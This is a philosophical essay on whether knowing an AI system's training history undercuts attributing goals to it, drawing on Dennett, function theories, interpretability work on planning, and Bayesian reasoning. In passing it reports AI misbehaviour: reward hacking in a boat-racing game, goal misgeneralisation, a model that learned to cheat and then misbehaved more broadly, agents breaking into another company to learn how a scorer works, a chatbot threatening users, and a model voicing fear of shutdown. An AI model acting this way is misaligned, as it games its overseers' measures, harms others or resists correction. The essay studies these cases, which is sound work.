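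Philosophers disagree about how far Kim's wider views allow for purposive explanations. Lee McIntyre reads him as holding that, wherever the mental depends on the physical, only the reductive explanation of an event is genuine. *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (2016) distinguishes Kim's earlier position from his later one. Kim came to exclude mental causes even when they depend on physical ones, because he thought the physical cause was enough by itself, but he did not make the same change for explanations. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, argue that he can keep the principle only by giving up his criticism of nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical ones without being reducible to them.

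In *Causas excludentes*, Fuhrmann and Mendonça defend Kim and distinguish causing behaviour from explaining it. They hold that a mental property can help to explain a movement without causing it, provided that some causally relevant property underlies the mental one. An evaluator who accepts this can still use the boat's goal to explain its turns and predict the next one, even if the goal has no causal power beyond that of the parameters underlying it.

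*Mechanism and purpose*, a defence of purposive explanation in biology, rejects Kim's principle altogether. It argues that each kind of explanation rests on its own invariance, a relation that holds as circumstances vary. A mechanistic explanation needs a stable relation between a mechanism and its effect, and a purposive one needs a stable relation between a goal and whatever means lead to it. Both can be complete, and replacing either with the other loses something. Even on this generous view, the boat might not qualify for a purposive explanation. If it kept circling after someone moved the targets, it would not be adjusting its means to a goal of collecting points.

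### When a mechanistic explanation does defeat a purposive one

Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, thought people find premise 2 so plausible because they have generalised from misleading examples. In one, a man seems normal but cannot say the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a small lesion in the speech centre of his brain, and both explanations fail.

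Dennett pointed out that we mostly give physical explanations of behaviour when something has gone wrong, so we come to associate them with a failure of reason. For example, an explanation that cites a brain lesion is very short and shows that on one point the man does not respond to reasons. Dennett contrasted this with a case in which a scientist hands over twenty volumes describing a man's entire behavioural control system. Those volumes would have to explain how the man responds to arguments, bribes and new information, so they would describe his responsiveness to reasons. Dennett also noted that a calculator's circuits may force it to answer 108 when someone multiplies 18 by 6, but this gives us no reason to doubt that 108 is correct.

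He did think that some mechanistic discoveries count against purpose. His example, taken from Dean Wooldridge, is the Sphex wasp, which paralyses a cricket as food for its young. The wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance to its burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, it brings the cricket back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. On one occasion the wasp did this forty times, which showed that a routine that had looked thoughtful was rigid.

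The wasp example suggests a better version of premise 2, that a mechanistic explanation defeats a purposive one if it shows that the behaviour would not change as the goal requires when circumstances differ. Finding that the boat follows a fixed sequence of turns, triggered by the look of one lagoon, would defeat the purposive explanation, while finding that it chooses each turn using a representation of where the targets are would support it. The explanation that engineers trained the boat by gradient-based optimisation is compatible with either mechanism.

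Dennett added that any finite mechanism, including a person, will be rigid in some circumstances, so rationality is a matter of degree. This was part of his answer to Alasdair MacIntyre, who had argued that rational behaviour cannot have sufficient causes that operate independently of deliberation. Strander objects in *Tropism and Equivocation* that Dennett changed MacIntyre's definition. MacIntyre called behaviour rational if some logically relevant consideration could influence it, but in the argument Dennett answered, a rational system must respond to every such consideration. Strander's reading fits the passage Dennett quotes. However, the correction does not help premise 2, because a finite mechanism can meet MacIntyre's weaker requirement more easily.

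### Patterns that save effort

A critic might accept all this and still say that goals are only a convenient way of talking. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every detail, even if the description contains some errors. He illustrated this with pictures of black and white bars with varying amounts of random noise.

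Information theory can put numbers on this idea. Listing a picture of 900 dots one by one takes 900 bits. Someone could instead describe the bars in a few words and then list the dots that don't fit. If a proportion *p* of the dots are wrong at random, the corrections take on average about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

bits. With 1 per cent of the dots wrong, that is about 73 bits. With 25 per cent wrong it is about 730, and with 50 per cent it is the full 900, so mentioning the bars saves nothing.

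The same reasoning applies to a record of the boat's movements. If someone tests the boat on a hundred courses with the targets in different places and it usually heads for them, "it goes where the points are" replaces a hundred separate descriptions and needs only a few corrections. If it circles in the same spot every time, "it circles there" is the better description. A record from the original lagoon alone gives no reason to prefer the description that mentions a goal, because both fit equally well and the circling description is at least as short.

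### Natural selection and its limits as a parallel

Natural selection is a mechanistic process with no goals, yet it explains how animals came to have them. Foxes that could track prey and change course with it left more offspring than foxes that could not. Knowing this gives us no reason to deny that a fox chasing a rabbit is trying to catch it. Likewise, the fact that blind optimisation produced a system does not by itself show that the system has no goals.

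Gradient-based optimisation is in one respect more directed than natural selection. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, stressed that selection can only filter. It tends to keep useful variations when they appear, but on the orthodox view the process that generates variations does not respond to what would be useful. A gradient update does respond to it, though it has no foresight and follows only the local slope. Reinforcement learning is partly like selection, since the boat had to come across the lagoon before any update could make it return.

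The two processes also differ in the consequences of failure. A fox that catches nothing starves, so its goals serve its own survival. When a network scores badly, its parameters change, which doesn't obviously harm it. The parallel therefore gives little support to the idea that trained systems have interests or welfare, but a system can be goal-directed without having either.

The range of circumstances probably matters most. Foxes hunted in many kinds of country and weather, against prey that tried to escape, so a fixed sequence of movements would have failed. A boat that trains on one unchanging course can do very well with a fixed sequence. Evolution also produced rigid routines, as the wasp shows. The parallel therefore supports the possibility that training produces goals and suggests that varied training makes them more likely, but what training has produced in a particular network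 is a separate empirical question.

### Functions that come from a history of selection

Some theories go further and treat a history of selection as what gives a thing its purpose. In *Functions* (1973), Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. Ruth Millikan developed a more detailed theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, a thing's proper function is roughly what its ancestors did that explains why they were copied, so the function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg even though most sperm never do.

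The boat's tendency to circle meets Wright's conditions. The network has this tendency because circling earned reward in training, and the boat earns points by circling because the network has the tendency. On this view, learning the training history gives an observer a reason to say that the circling is *for* points, whereas premise 1 was meant to lead to the opposite conclusion.

Something can have a function without having a goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it does not look for another way to pump if an artery is blocked. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that reinforcement learning produces agents with goals and supervised learning does not. Supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct answers, improves each output separately as a response to its input. Reinforcement learning is also sensitive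 to what an output leads to, because an action can change what the system encounters next and so affect its later rewards. If Butlin is right, learning that a language model was trained to predict text would give an observer a much weaker reason to attribute goals to it than learning that it was also rewarded for completing long tasks.

Under these theories, it is hard to say exactly what the goal is. In the lagoon, every turn that earned points also hit the same three targets in the same place, so the history fits equally well with circling being for points, for hitting targets in general, or for hitting those three. Dennett doubted that any deeper fact settles such questions, and remarked that what one theorist sees as a unifying concept another will see as "a mere disjunction of tropisms" (fixed responses to stimuli). An evaluator still needs to distinguish the three descriptions, because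 they imply different behaviour when the targets move.

Theories that base function on a history of selection face a further difficulty. Suppose random numbers happened to produce a network identical to the boat's. On these theories, its circling would have no function because the network has no history of selection, yet it would behave the same way in every test. Such a theory may be right about what functions are, but it cannot cover everything evaluators want to know when they ask what a system is trying to do.

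### Lookup tables and borrowed goals

Other philosophers deny that intelligent behaviour, however varied, is enough for a mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence of its own, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on what it does.

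No real network could work entirely from a lookup table. If only ten continuations made sense at each of 100 steps, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A network with billions of parameters must use a more compact method for most of what it does. But it could contain something like a small table for a narrow set of familiar situations, and a boat that has only a routine for one lagoon can be pictured this way. Block's example is a reason to examine what a system computes at run time, but it doesn't support the claim that a system trained by gradient descent must lack goals, since training can produce many kinds of computation.

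Another position accepts that an AI system pursues goals but holds that the goals belong to the people who set them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) gives a moderate version, describing an "agentic tool" as a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. Dennett gave the simpler case of a vending machine that rejects counterfeit coins, where whether a particular rejection counts as an error depends on the purposes of the machine's users. But he did not conclude that artefacts are a special case, and he challenged his opponents to say which features of more sophisticated systems would make the difference.

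The boat is an awkward case for this position, because nobody wanted it to circle in a lagoon. OpenAI's researchers chose the score as the reward only as a measure of racing, and they would have changed it if they had foreseen the result. So if the boat pursues points at the expense of the race, it is strange to say that the goal is OpenAI's just because its researchers chose the reward.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for a goal to be a system's own. In a weaker sense, a goal is the system's own if the system adjusts its actions to reach it. A stronger sense requires that the system chose the goal, or could reflect on it and reject it. An employee who works hard to meet a sales target has that goal in the weaker sense, even if her manager set it and she has never questioned it. Someone who requires the stronger sense can reasonably deny that present AI systems have goals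 of their own. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will find a way round a blocked route needs only the weaker sense.

### "It is just" arguments

People often reduce the argument from mechanism to the word "just", as when they say that a language model is *just* predicting the next word or *just* multiplying matrices. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which is denying that a system has some capacity merely because its operations can be described in simpler terms. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it consists of hammers hitting strings. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a similar charge in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), and argue that we should start from what language models visibly do, such as answering questions, and reason from there to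 beliefs and intentions.

Freire and colleagues report a further claim by Cappelen and Dever, that the impression of an agent quickly disappears in a conversation with ELIZA but survives with a large language model. Freire and colleagues object that the accuracy of language models can decline over long conversations, and that even consistent behaviour does not show that users are right to attribute a mind to the model, because better performance could simply make the illusion stronger. The first objection is weak, since people also lose track in long conversations without ceasing to have intentions. The second is more serious. Cappelen and Dever can show that a mechanistic description does not refute the attribution, but they still need evidence for it, and the strength of users' impressions is poor evidence.

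"It is just X" is not always a fallacy. It is a bad argument without a reason why X could not have the capacity in question, but it can be a good argument with one. We cannot predict from "the boat is just multiplying matrices" what the boat will do when the targets move, because matrix multiplication can implement either a fixed routine or a search for points. But "the boat is just repeating a sequence of turns that it learned for this lagoon" implies that it will keep circling in empty water, and if that is true, the boat was not pursuing the points.

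## What gradient-based training leaves inside a network

The boat's training history does not show whether it repeats a learned sequence of turns or steers towards the targets. Researchers can investigate what a finished network computes by putting it in a situation where the possible computations would lead to different actions, or by examining and altering its internal activity.

### How one procedure produces different networks

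Suppose a network moves a game character left or right based on two numbers. The number *x* is +1 if a coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and *y* gives the direction of the end of the level in the same way. The network outputs *ax* + *by*, and the character moves right if the result is positive. In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so *x* and *y* are both 1 and the correct output is 1. The squared-error loss is (*a* + *b* − 1)², which is zero for any *a* and *b* that add up to 1.

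The slope of this loss is the same for both parameters, so each update changes them by the same amount. A network that starts with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.1 ends with 0.8 and 0.2, and one that starts with 0.1 and 0.7 ends with 0.2 and 0.8. Both are now perfect on the training levels. If someone puts the coin on the left, the first network outputs −0.6 and the character turns back for it, while the second outputs 0.6 and the character walks on. The two networks had the same data, loss and update rule, and differed only in their random starting values.

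Some features are also easier to learn than others. If the coin is faint, so that *x* is 0.1 instead of 1, and both parameters start at zero, each update changes *a* by only a tenth as much as *b*. Training ends with *a* at about 0.1 and *b* at about 0.99. The coin then contributes about 1 per cent of the output, which depends almost entirely on the end of the level. Researchers call a tendency to favour one solution over another an inductive bias. These biases are much harder to work out for a network with millions of parameters.

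### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in a real agent. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising one route, but in training the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

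This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. It differs from the boat's reward hacking, where OpenAI had rewarded the wrong thing and the boat scored well. In CoinRun the reward was the intended one, but the agent scored badly once the coin moved. Someone who knew exactly what the agent had been rewarded for would have expected it to go for the coin.

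A character running to the end will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. The toy network suggests why a few such levels can be enough. When the coin is on the left and the end is on the right, the correct output is −1, and only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 give the right answer in both kinds of level. An observer who understood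 gradient-based optimisation in general would therefore still need to know where the coins had been in training to predict what the agent would do.

When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent carried on through all 114 times that it reached the wall, so "It wants to reach the end wall", a natural revised description, would also have been wrong. Yet the agent's critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. The same history of rewards for coins had produced one stand-in for the coin in the critic and a different one in the part that chose the actions.

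In another of their experiments, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm.

These results are better evidence of what the agents were not pursuing than of what they were. "Move right" may describe a goal or a trained routine of running right and jumping when something is in the way. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation so that it requires goal-directed behaviour, which they check with a formula that compares how well a goal and a fixed policy each account for the agent's movements. They applied the formula only in a small grid world, because the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for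 the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started from a new place.

### Plans in a network that nobody built to plan

Knowledge of training can also lead an observer to expect too little. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game in which to try out moves. An observer who knew only this might expect the agent to have learned just a large collection of reactions.

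The researchers used linear probes to look for plans. These are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square, and had just 160 parameters, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. The probes still did far better than similar ones that received the raw board.

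Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The network sometimes seemed to start with an obvious route and replace it when it turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the decoded plans predicted its later actions better, as one would expect if it was using the time to search.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers added the probes' vectors to its internal activity. In 200 levels designed for the test, the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and it took the short one without intervention. They then added the vector for "never" to squares on the short path and a directional vector at the start of the long one. With these changes, the agent solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer altered. In another 200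 levels, the researchers tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route, and succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent.

Random vectors of similar size also worked in roughly 30 per cent of the path levels and between 4 and 32 per cent of the box levels. Simply disturbing the network can evidently be enough to send it the long way, so the evidence is the difference between the two sets of figures, which is large, especially for the paths.

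In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, but did not investigate whether it could plan more generally. Bush and colleagues' evidence is more complete, though their main results come from one small network whose internal layout matches the board square by square, which makes plans unusually easy to find. "It's planning to push the box round the wall" would be a fairly accurate description of that network's run-time computation, even though the training procedure included nothing about plans.

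### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Language models first learn to predict the next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, also looks further ahead. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written most of the line without a rhyme in mind and chosen one only at the end.

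The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from more interpretable units, called features, and traced which of them contributed to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" in the original model made it tend to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. In the carrot poem, the same kind of alteration had an effect only at the line break.

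So this model sometimes chooses a word several words ahead and writes towards it. How often it does so is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist.

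Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a method that needs less computation on 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. It produced the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the middle of the line must already have favoured that rhyme.

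Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal among language models. That may be too strong, because in most of the models steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Altering the activity there might change the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, rather than a plan for the next line. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* concludes more cautiously that models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

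### Why a decodable goal need not be a used one

If a probe can decode information from a network's activity, that information is present there, but the network may not use it. For example, the coin's location could still be decodable from the activity of a CoinRun agent that runs past every coin.

Activation patching tests whether what a network holds at a given place affects its output. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some of the internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. Steering, which Maar and colleagues used and Bush and colleagues used in a similar form, adds a chosen vector instead. It shows that behaviour responds to activity in that direction, but it can push the network into states it would never reach by itself. A model that writes about "green" after researchers add a vector for "green" need not have been planning anything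 beforehand. Steering is more convincing when the same activity also appears in ordinary runs and predicts what the network does, as it did in Sokoban.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probes and patching on rhyming couplets, and the two methods gave different results. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. The researchers then patched the line break, replacing its activity with that from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, whichever layer the researchers patched, although patching the last word of the first line did change their rhymes.

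In those two models, the information at the line break was readable but made almost no difference. Ma and Rui suggest that the information may be there only because the models attend to the rhyme word at that point. The models seem to go back to the rhyme word as they write. A failed patch is not conclusive, since a network may hold the same information in several places and rely on another copy when one changes. The patching also used only five pairs of prompts. But an observer with only the probe results would have credited all three models with the same plan.

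The same gap appears in research on language models acting as agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. From the model's internal activity they could decode a blurred version of the map, which on average placed the goal less than two squares from its true position. They could also predict the model's next move after it had reasoned, with 66 per cent accuracy compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Their best accuracy for predicting five moves in a row was 7.3 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

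On average, 58 per cent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the blurred, decoded one. This suggests that the agent was pursuing the goal with mistaken beliefs about where things were. Some of these matches must be chance, though, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid are often equally good. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

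When Arghal and colleagues patched in activity from a grid with the goal in a different place, the agent's choices changed only if they patched every layer at once. Patching one layer at a time, at the tokens they had tested, had no effect, and they leave open whether the decoded map causes the agent's moves. The prompt also gives the position of the goal square, so decoding it shows only that the model has registered part of its input. The same probes decode walls too, though less accurately, and nobody would call walls the agent's goals. To identify a position as the agent's goal, researchers would have to change the relevant activity and see the agent head for a different place.

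The agent did equally well when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected the grid, as a system that tracks the goal should. But when they left a useless key on the grid, it picked the key up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers think the model may have learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games.

### Characters from the training text

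If they are right, the agent went for the key because players in its training data do. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to everything a chatbot appears to want. They mainly consider models that have only been pretrained. When such a model continues a dialogue, it produces what a person or fictional character in its training text might say next. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and claimed to be in love with one. On this account, it was continuing familiar kinds of story, and although the character appears to have goals, the model producing it has none. They call this "role-play all the way down", meaning that no true self lies behind the parts the model plays.

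In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers yes or no to each question, and finally names the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its answers. A person who had chosen an object at the start would not do this, but the chatbot had only kept its answers consistent with one another.

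Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could avoid the problem by recording its choice in text hidden from the user. Agents that write chains of thought can do this. The rhyming experiments show that a model can also prepare a choice without writing it down, although Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active, which looks more like a set of candidates than a decision.

The role-play account and the view that training gives a model a stable goal make different predictions. If a model is playing a character, its apparent aims should change when the prompt suggests a different character or plot, and may differ when it answers the same prompt again. They should also resemble aims common in its training text, such as a rogue AI's wish to protect itself, even if no reward ever favoured them. A goal learned through reinforcement should persist when the character or plot changes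 and have some connection with what earned reward. By this standard, the Hugging Face agents' interest in the scorer looks more like a product of reinforcement, since stories about rogue AI systems often include escapes but rarely include programs that mark tests. The agents' talk of sacrifice could more easily have come from fiction.

Many models have since had a great deal of reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to defend the claim that they only role-play. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a version of the claim in which a model learns to simulate many characters from text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Shanahan and colleagues offered role-play as an antidote to anthropomorphism, but Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about the Assistant, because they expect a character modelled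 on people to behave in some ways like a person. Explaining a model's behaviour in terms of purposes could then help to predict it, even if the explanation describes only the character.

### "It was only rewarded for that"

If later training refines a character, what a model learns from a reward may depend on what the rewarded action suggests about the character performing it. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, reports an effect of this kind. A model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, learning to cheat no longer had the same effect on its other behaviour.

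On the persona account, rewarding a model for cheating when it is forbidden would strengthen a dishonest character, because someone who cheats in that situation is probably dishonest in other ways. Rewarding a shortcut taken with permission would not have this effect, because someone who takes one is only doing as they were told.

Two papers on this technique, which researchers call inoculation prompting, report that instructing a model to misbehave during training can improve its behaviour afterwards. In *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and nielsrolf (2026) offer a less psychological explanation that may account for some of this effect. A model might learn to misbehave when the instruction is present, and so appear well behaved in tests that leave it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common interventions can leave this sort of misalignment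 hidden until something in the context triggers it. If so, the bad behaviour should return when something in a new prompt resembles the training instruction, whereas it should rarely return if the persona explanation is right.

Either explanation weakens the argument that an AI system's behaviour can be dismissed because the system was only rewarded for it. Even if that is true of the rewards, an update that makes one action more likely in one context also changes parameters that the network uses in others, and the reward alone does not determine what happens there. The CoinRun agent earned reward only for coins, but it ran past them. In Anthropic's study, cheating earned reward with or without permission, but what else the model learned from cheating depended on a few words in the prompt.

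## How training knowledge changes the weight of behavioural evidence

People who dismiss an AI system's behaviour because training rewarded it are overstating a sound point. Knowing what training rewarded does change how much the behaviour reveals about the system, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. In its odds form, the rule for comparing two hypotheses H and R after observing some behaviour B is

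P(H | B) / P(R | B) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(B | H) / P(B | R)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how probable H seemed relative to R before the observation. The second is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if H is true divided by its probability if R is true. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### Four calculations for the boat

Let H be the hypothesis that the boat-racing agent is goal-directed towards score, and R the hypothesis that it has only a trained routine of circling. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that one of the two is true. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

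An observer who knows nothing about the training starts with odds of 1:4, or a 20 per cent probability, that the boat is goal-directed (H). She thinks a boat that steers by points would probably end up circling, so P(circling | H) is 0.8. A boat with only a routine (R) could have learned a great many routines, and few of them would take it round the same three targets just as they reappear, so P(circling | R) is 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, which raises her odds on H to 4:1, or an 80 per cent probability.

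Then she learns that circling earned reward throughout training. If the boat has only a routine, that routine is now likely to be circling, so she raises P(circling | R) to 0.7. The ratio drops to 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, and the same prior odds give a probability of only 22 per cent.

Suppose she also learns that the boat trained on many courses with the targets in different places. A fixed routine would have done badly on most of them, so she should raise her prior odds of goal-direction. If she raises them to 1 to 1 and keeps the likelihood ratio for the circling at 1.14, the probability of goal-direction is 53 per cent.

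The observer at 22 per cent knows about the reward but not about any varied training. In a new setting, she sees the boat do something that suits a goal of scoring but that training never rewarded there. If this behaviour is ten times as probable under H as under R, her probability for H rises to 74 per cent.

| What the observer knows | Odds before the observation (H to R) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
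|---|---|---|---|
| The boat circles | 1 to 4 | 16 | 80% |
| It circles, and training rewarded circling | 1 to 4 | 1.14 | 22% |
| It circles, training rewarded circling, and the courses varied | 1 to 1 | 1.14 | 53% |
| As in the second row, plus suitable behaviour in a new setting | 2 to 7 | 10 | 74% |

Learning about the reward took away nearly all the support that the circling had seemed to give to a goal, but it was not evidence against one. Her estimate fell from 80 to 22 per cent, which is still slightly above the 20 per cent she started with. If she had heard about the reward before watching the boat, she would have had no reason to go below 20 per cent.

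Writing T for what the observer knows about training makes it clear where this knowledge enters:

P(H | B, T) / P(R | B, T) = [P(H | T) / P(R | T)] × [P(B | H, T) / P(B | R, T)]

T appears in both factors on the right and can move them in opposite directions. Training knowledge can therefore weaken a piece of behavioural evidence without being evidence against intent, and it can also make intent more probable before anyone has watched the system. An evaluator should not count one fact twice. If she lowers the prior because the boat "only learned to circle" and then lowers the ratio for the same reason, her final probability will be too low.

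Circling can be slight evidence against a goal. If training had been so thorough that a boat with only a routine would circle 95 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 0.8 / 0.95, or 0.84, and the probability of a goal would fall from 20 to about 17 per cent. Very regular behaviour is sometimes more likely from a routine than from a system that might find a better option.

### Explaining away

Druzdzel (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, describes explaining away as a pattern in which, once we have seen an effect, one possible cause becoming more likely makes the others less likely. The usual example comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted in *Unifying Computing and Cognition*. A man hears that his burglar alarm has gone off and fears a burglary. Then he learns of an earthquake that could also have set it off, and his fear subsides.

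Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1 per cent chance of happening on a given day, independently, and that either is certain to set off the alarm. The alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. Learning that there was an earthquake brings it back to 1 per cent, but no lower, because earthquakes do not make burglaries less likely. The probability in the boat example rose and fell in much the same way.

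The maxim Weizenbaum applied to ELIZA, "to explain is to explain away", makes a broader claim than the statistical idea of explaining away, in which one explanation weakens another only under certain conditions. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives a theorem that assumes the two causes are independent before anyone observes the effect. Earthquakes and burglaries meet that condition well enough, but training and goals do not, because training produces whatever is in the network, including any goal. The explanation that competes with the boat's having a goal is that it follows a routine, and the reward for circling matters because it strengthens that explanation.

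Learning that one cause is present can also make another more probable. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* gives the example of a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. If there is smoke, which might have come from something else, finding the flammable material makes ignition more probable. Something similar could happen if the boat reaches a new group of targets on the far side of a narrow channel. It might have drifted there by luck, or it might have had both a goal of scoring and the skill to steer through the channel. Learning that it practised steering through channels in training should make the goal more probable.

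General knowledge of gradient-based optimisation affects the weight of evidence differently from knowledge of particular rewards. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes discounting, in which new information about a rival cause weakens a hypothesis, from backgrounding, in which a cause drops out of an explanation because the alternative shares it. Gradient descent trained the boat under both hypotheses, so knowing this doesn't help us choose between them. Knowing that circling earned reward on every course can help, because it changes how probable the behaviour is under R.

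People seem to be fairly good at this kind of reasoning when the possible causes are clear. *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (2013) discusses experiments in which people judged whether one cause was present after learning that another was. Their answers roughly matched the results researchers got by applying Bayes' rule to the participants' own probabilities. If people reason this well about AI systems too, their errors may come less from miscalculating probabilities than from treating training and the goal as competing explanations.

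### Rewarded behaviour, familiar behaviour and other behaviour

To apply the rule, an evaluator needs to estimate how likely the behaviour would be if the system did not have the goal in question. Her knowledge of the system's training helps most with this estimate.

If training directly rewarded a behaviour, the behaviour was likely to appear with or without the goal, so the likelihood ratio will usually be close to 1. Circling in the lagoon is one example. Another is an agent that works hard to pass a test after long training on passing tests, which is how Catalini described the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Their effort adds little evidence that they had a goal of passing. But long training on varied tests is itself a reason to expect that goal, so an evaluator could reasonably have a high prior for it before watching them try.

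How likely training made a behaviour depends on how the behaviour is described. Training probably rewarded the model many times for "trying to pass", but probably not for "breaking into another company to find out how the scorer works". Without the model's training history, METR's investigators could not say how likely training had already made such a break-in.

A language model can also produce behaviour because it is common in the text it learned from. In 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations in which the company's language model LaMDA said it had a deep fear of being turned off. People have written a great deal about machines with this fear, and on the role-play account a model can continue such a story without having the fear. Suppose that, when asked about its fears, a model with a goal of staying on would give this answer with probability 0.6, and a model without that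 goal with probability 0.5. The answer would then be only 1.2 times as likely from a model with the goal, so it would be weak evidence of the goal. Actions can also be familiar from text, which may be why the agent that Arghal and colleagues tested went after a useless key.

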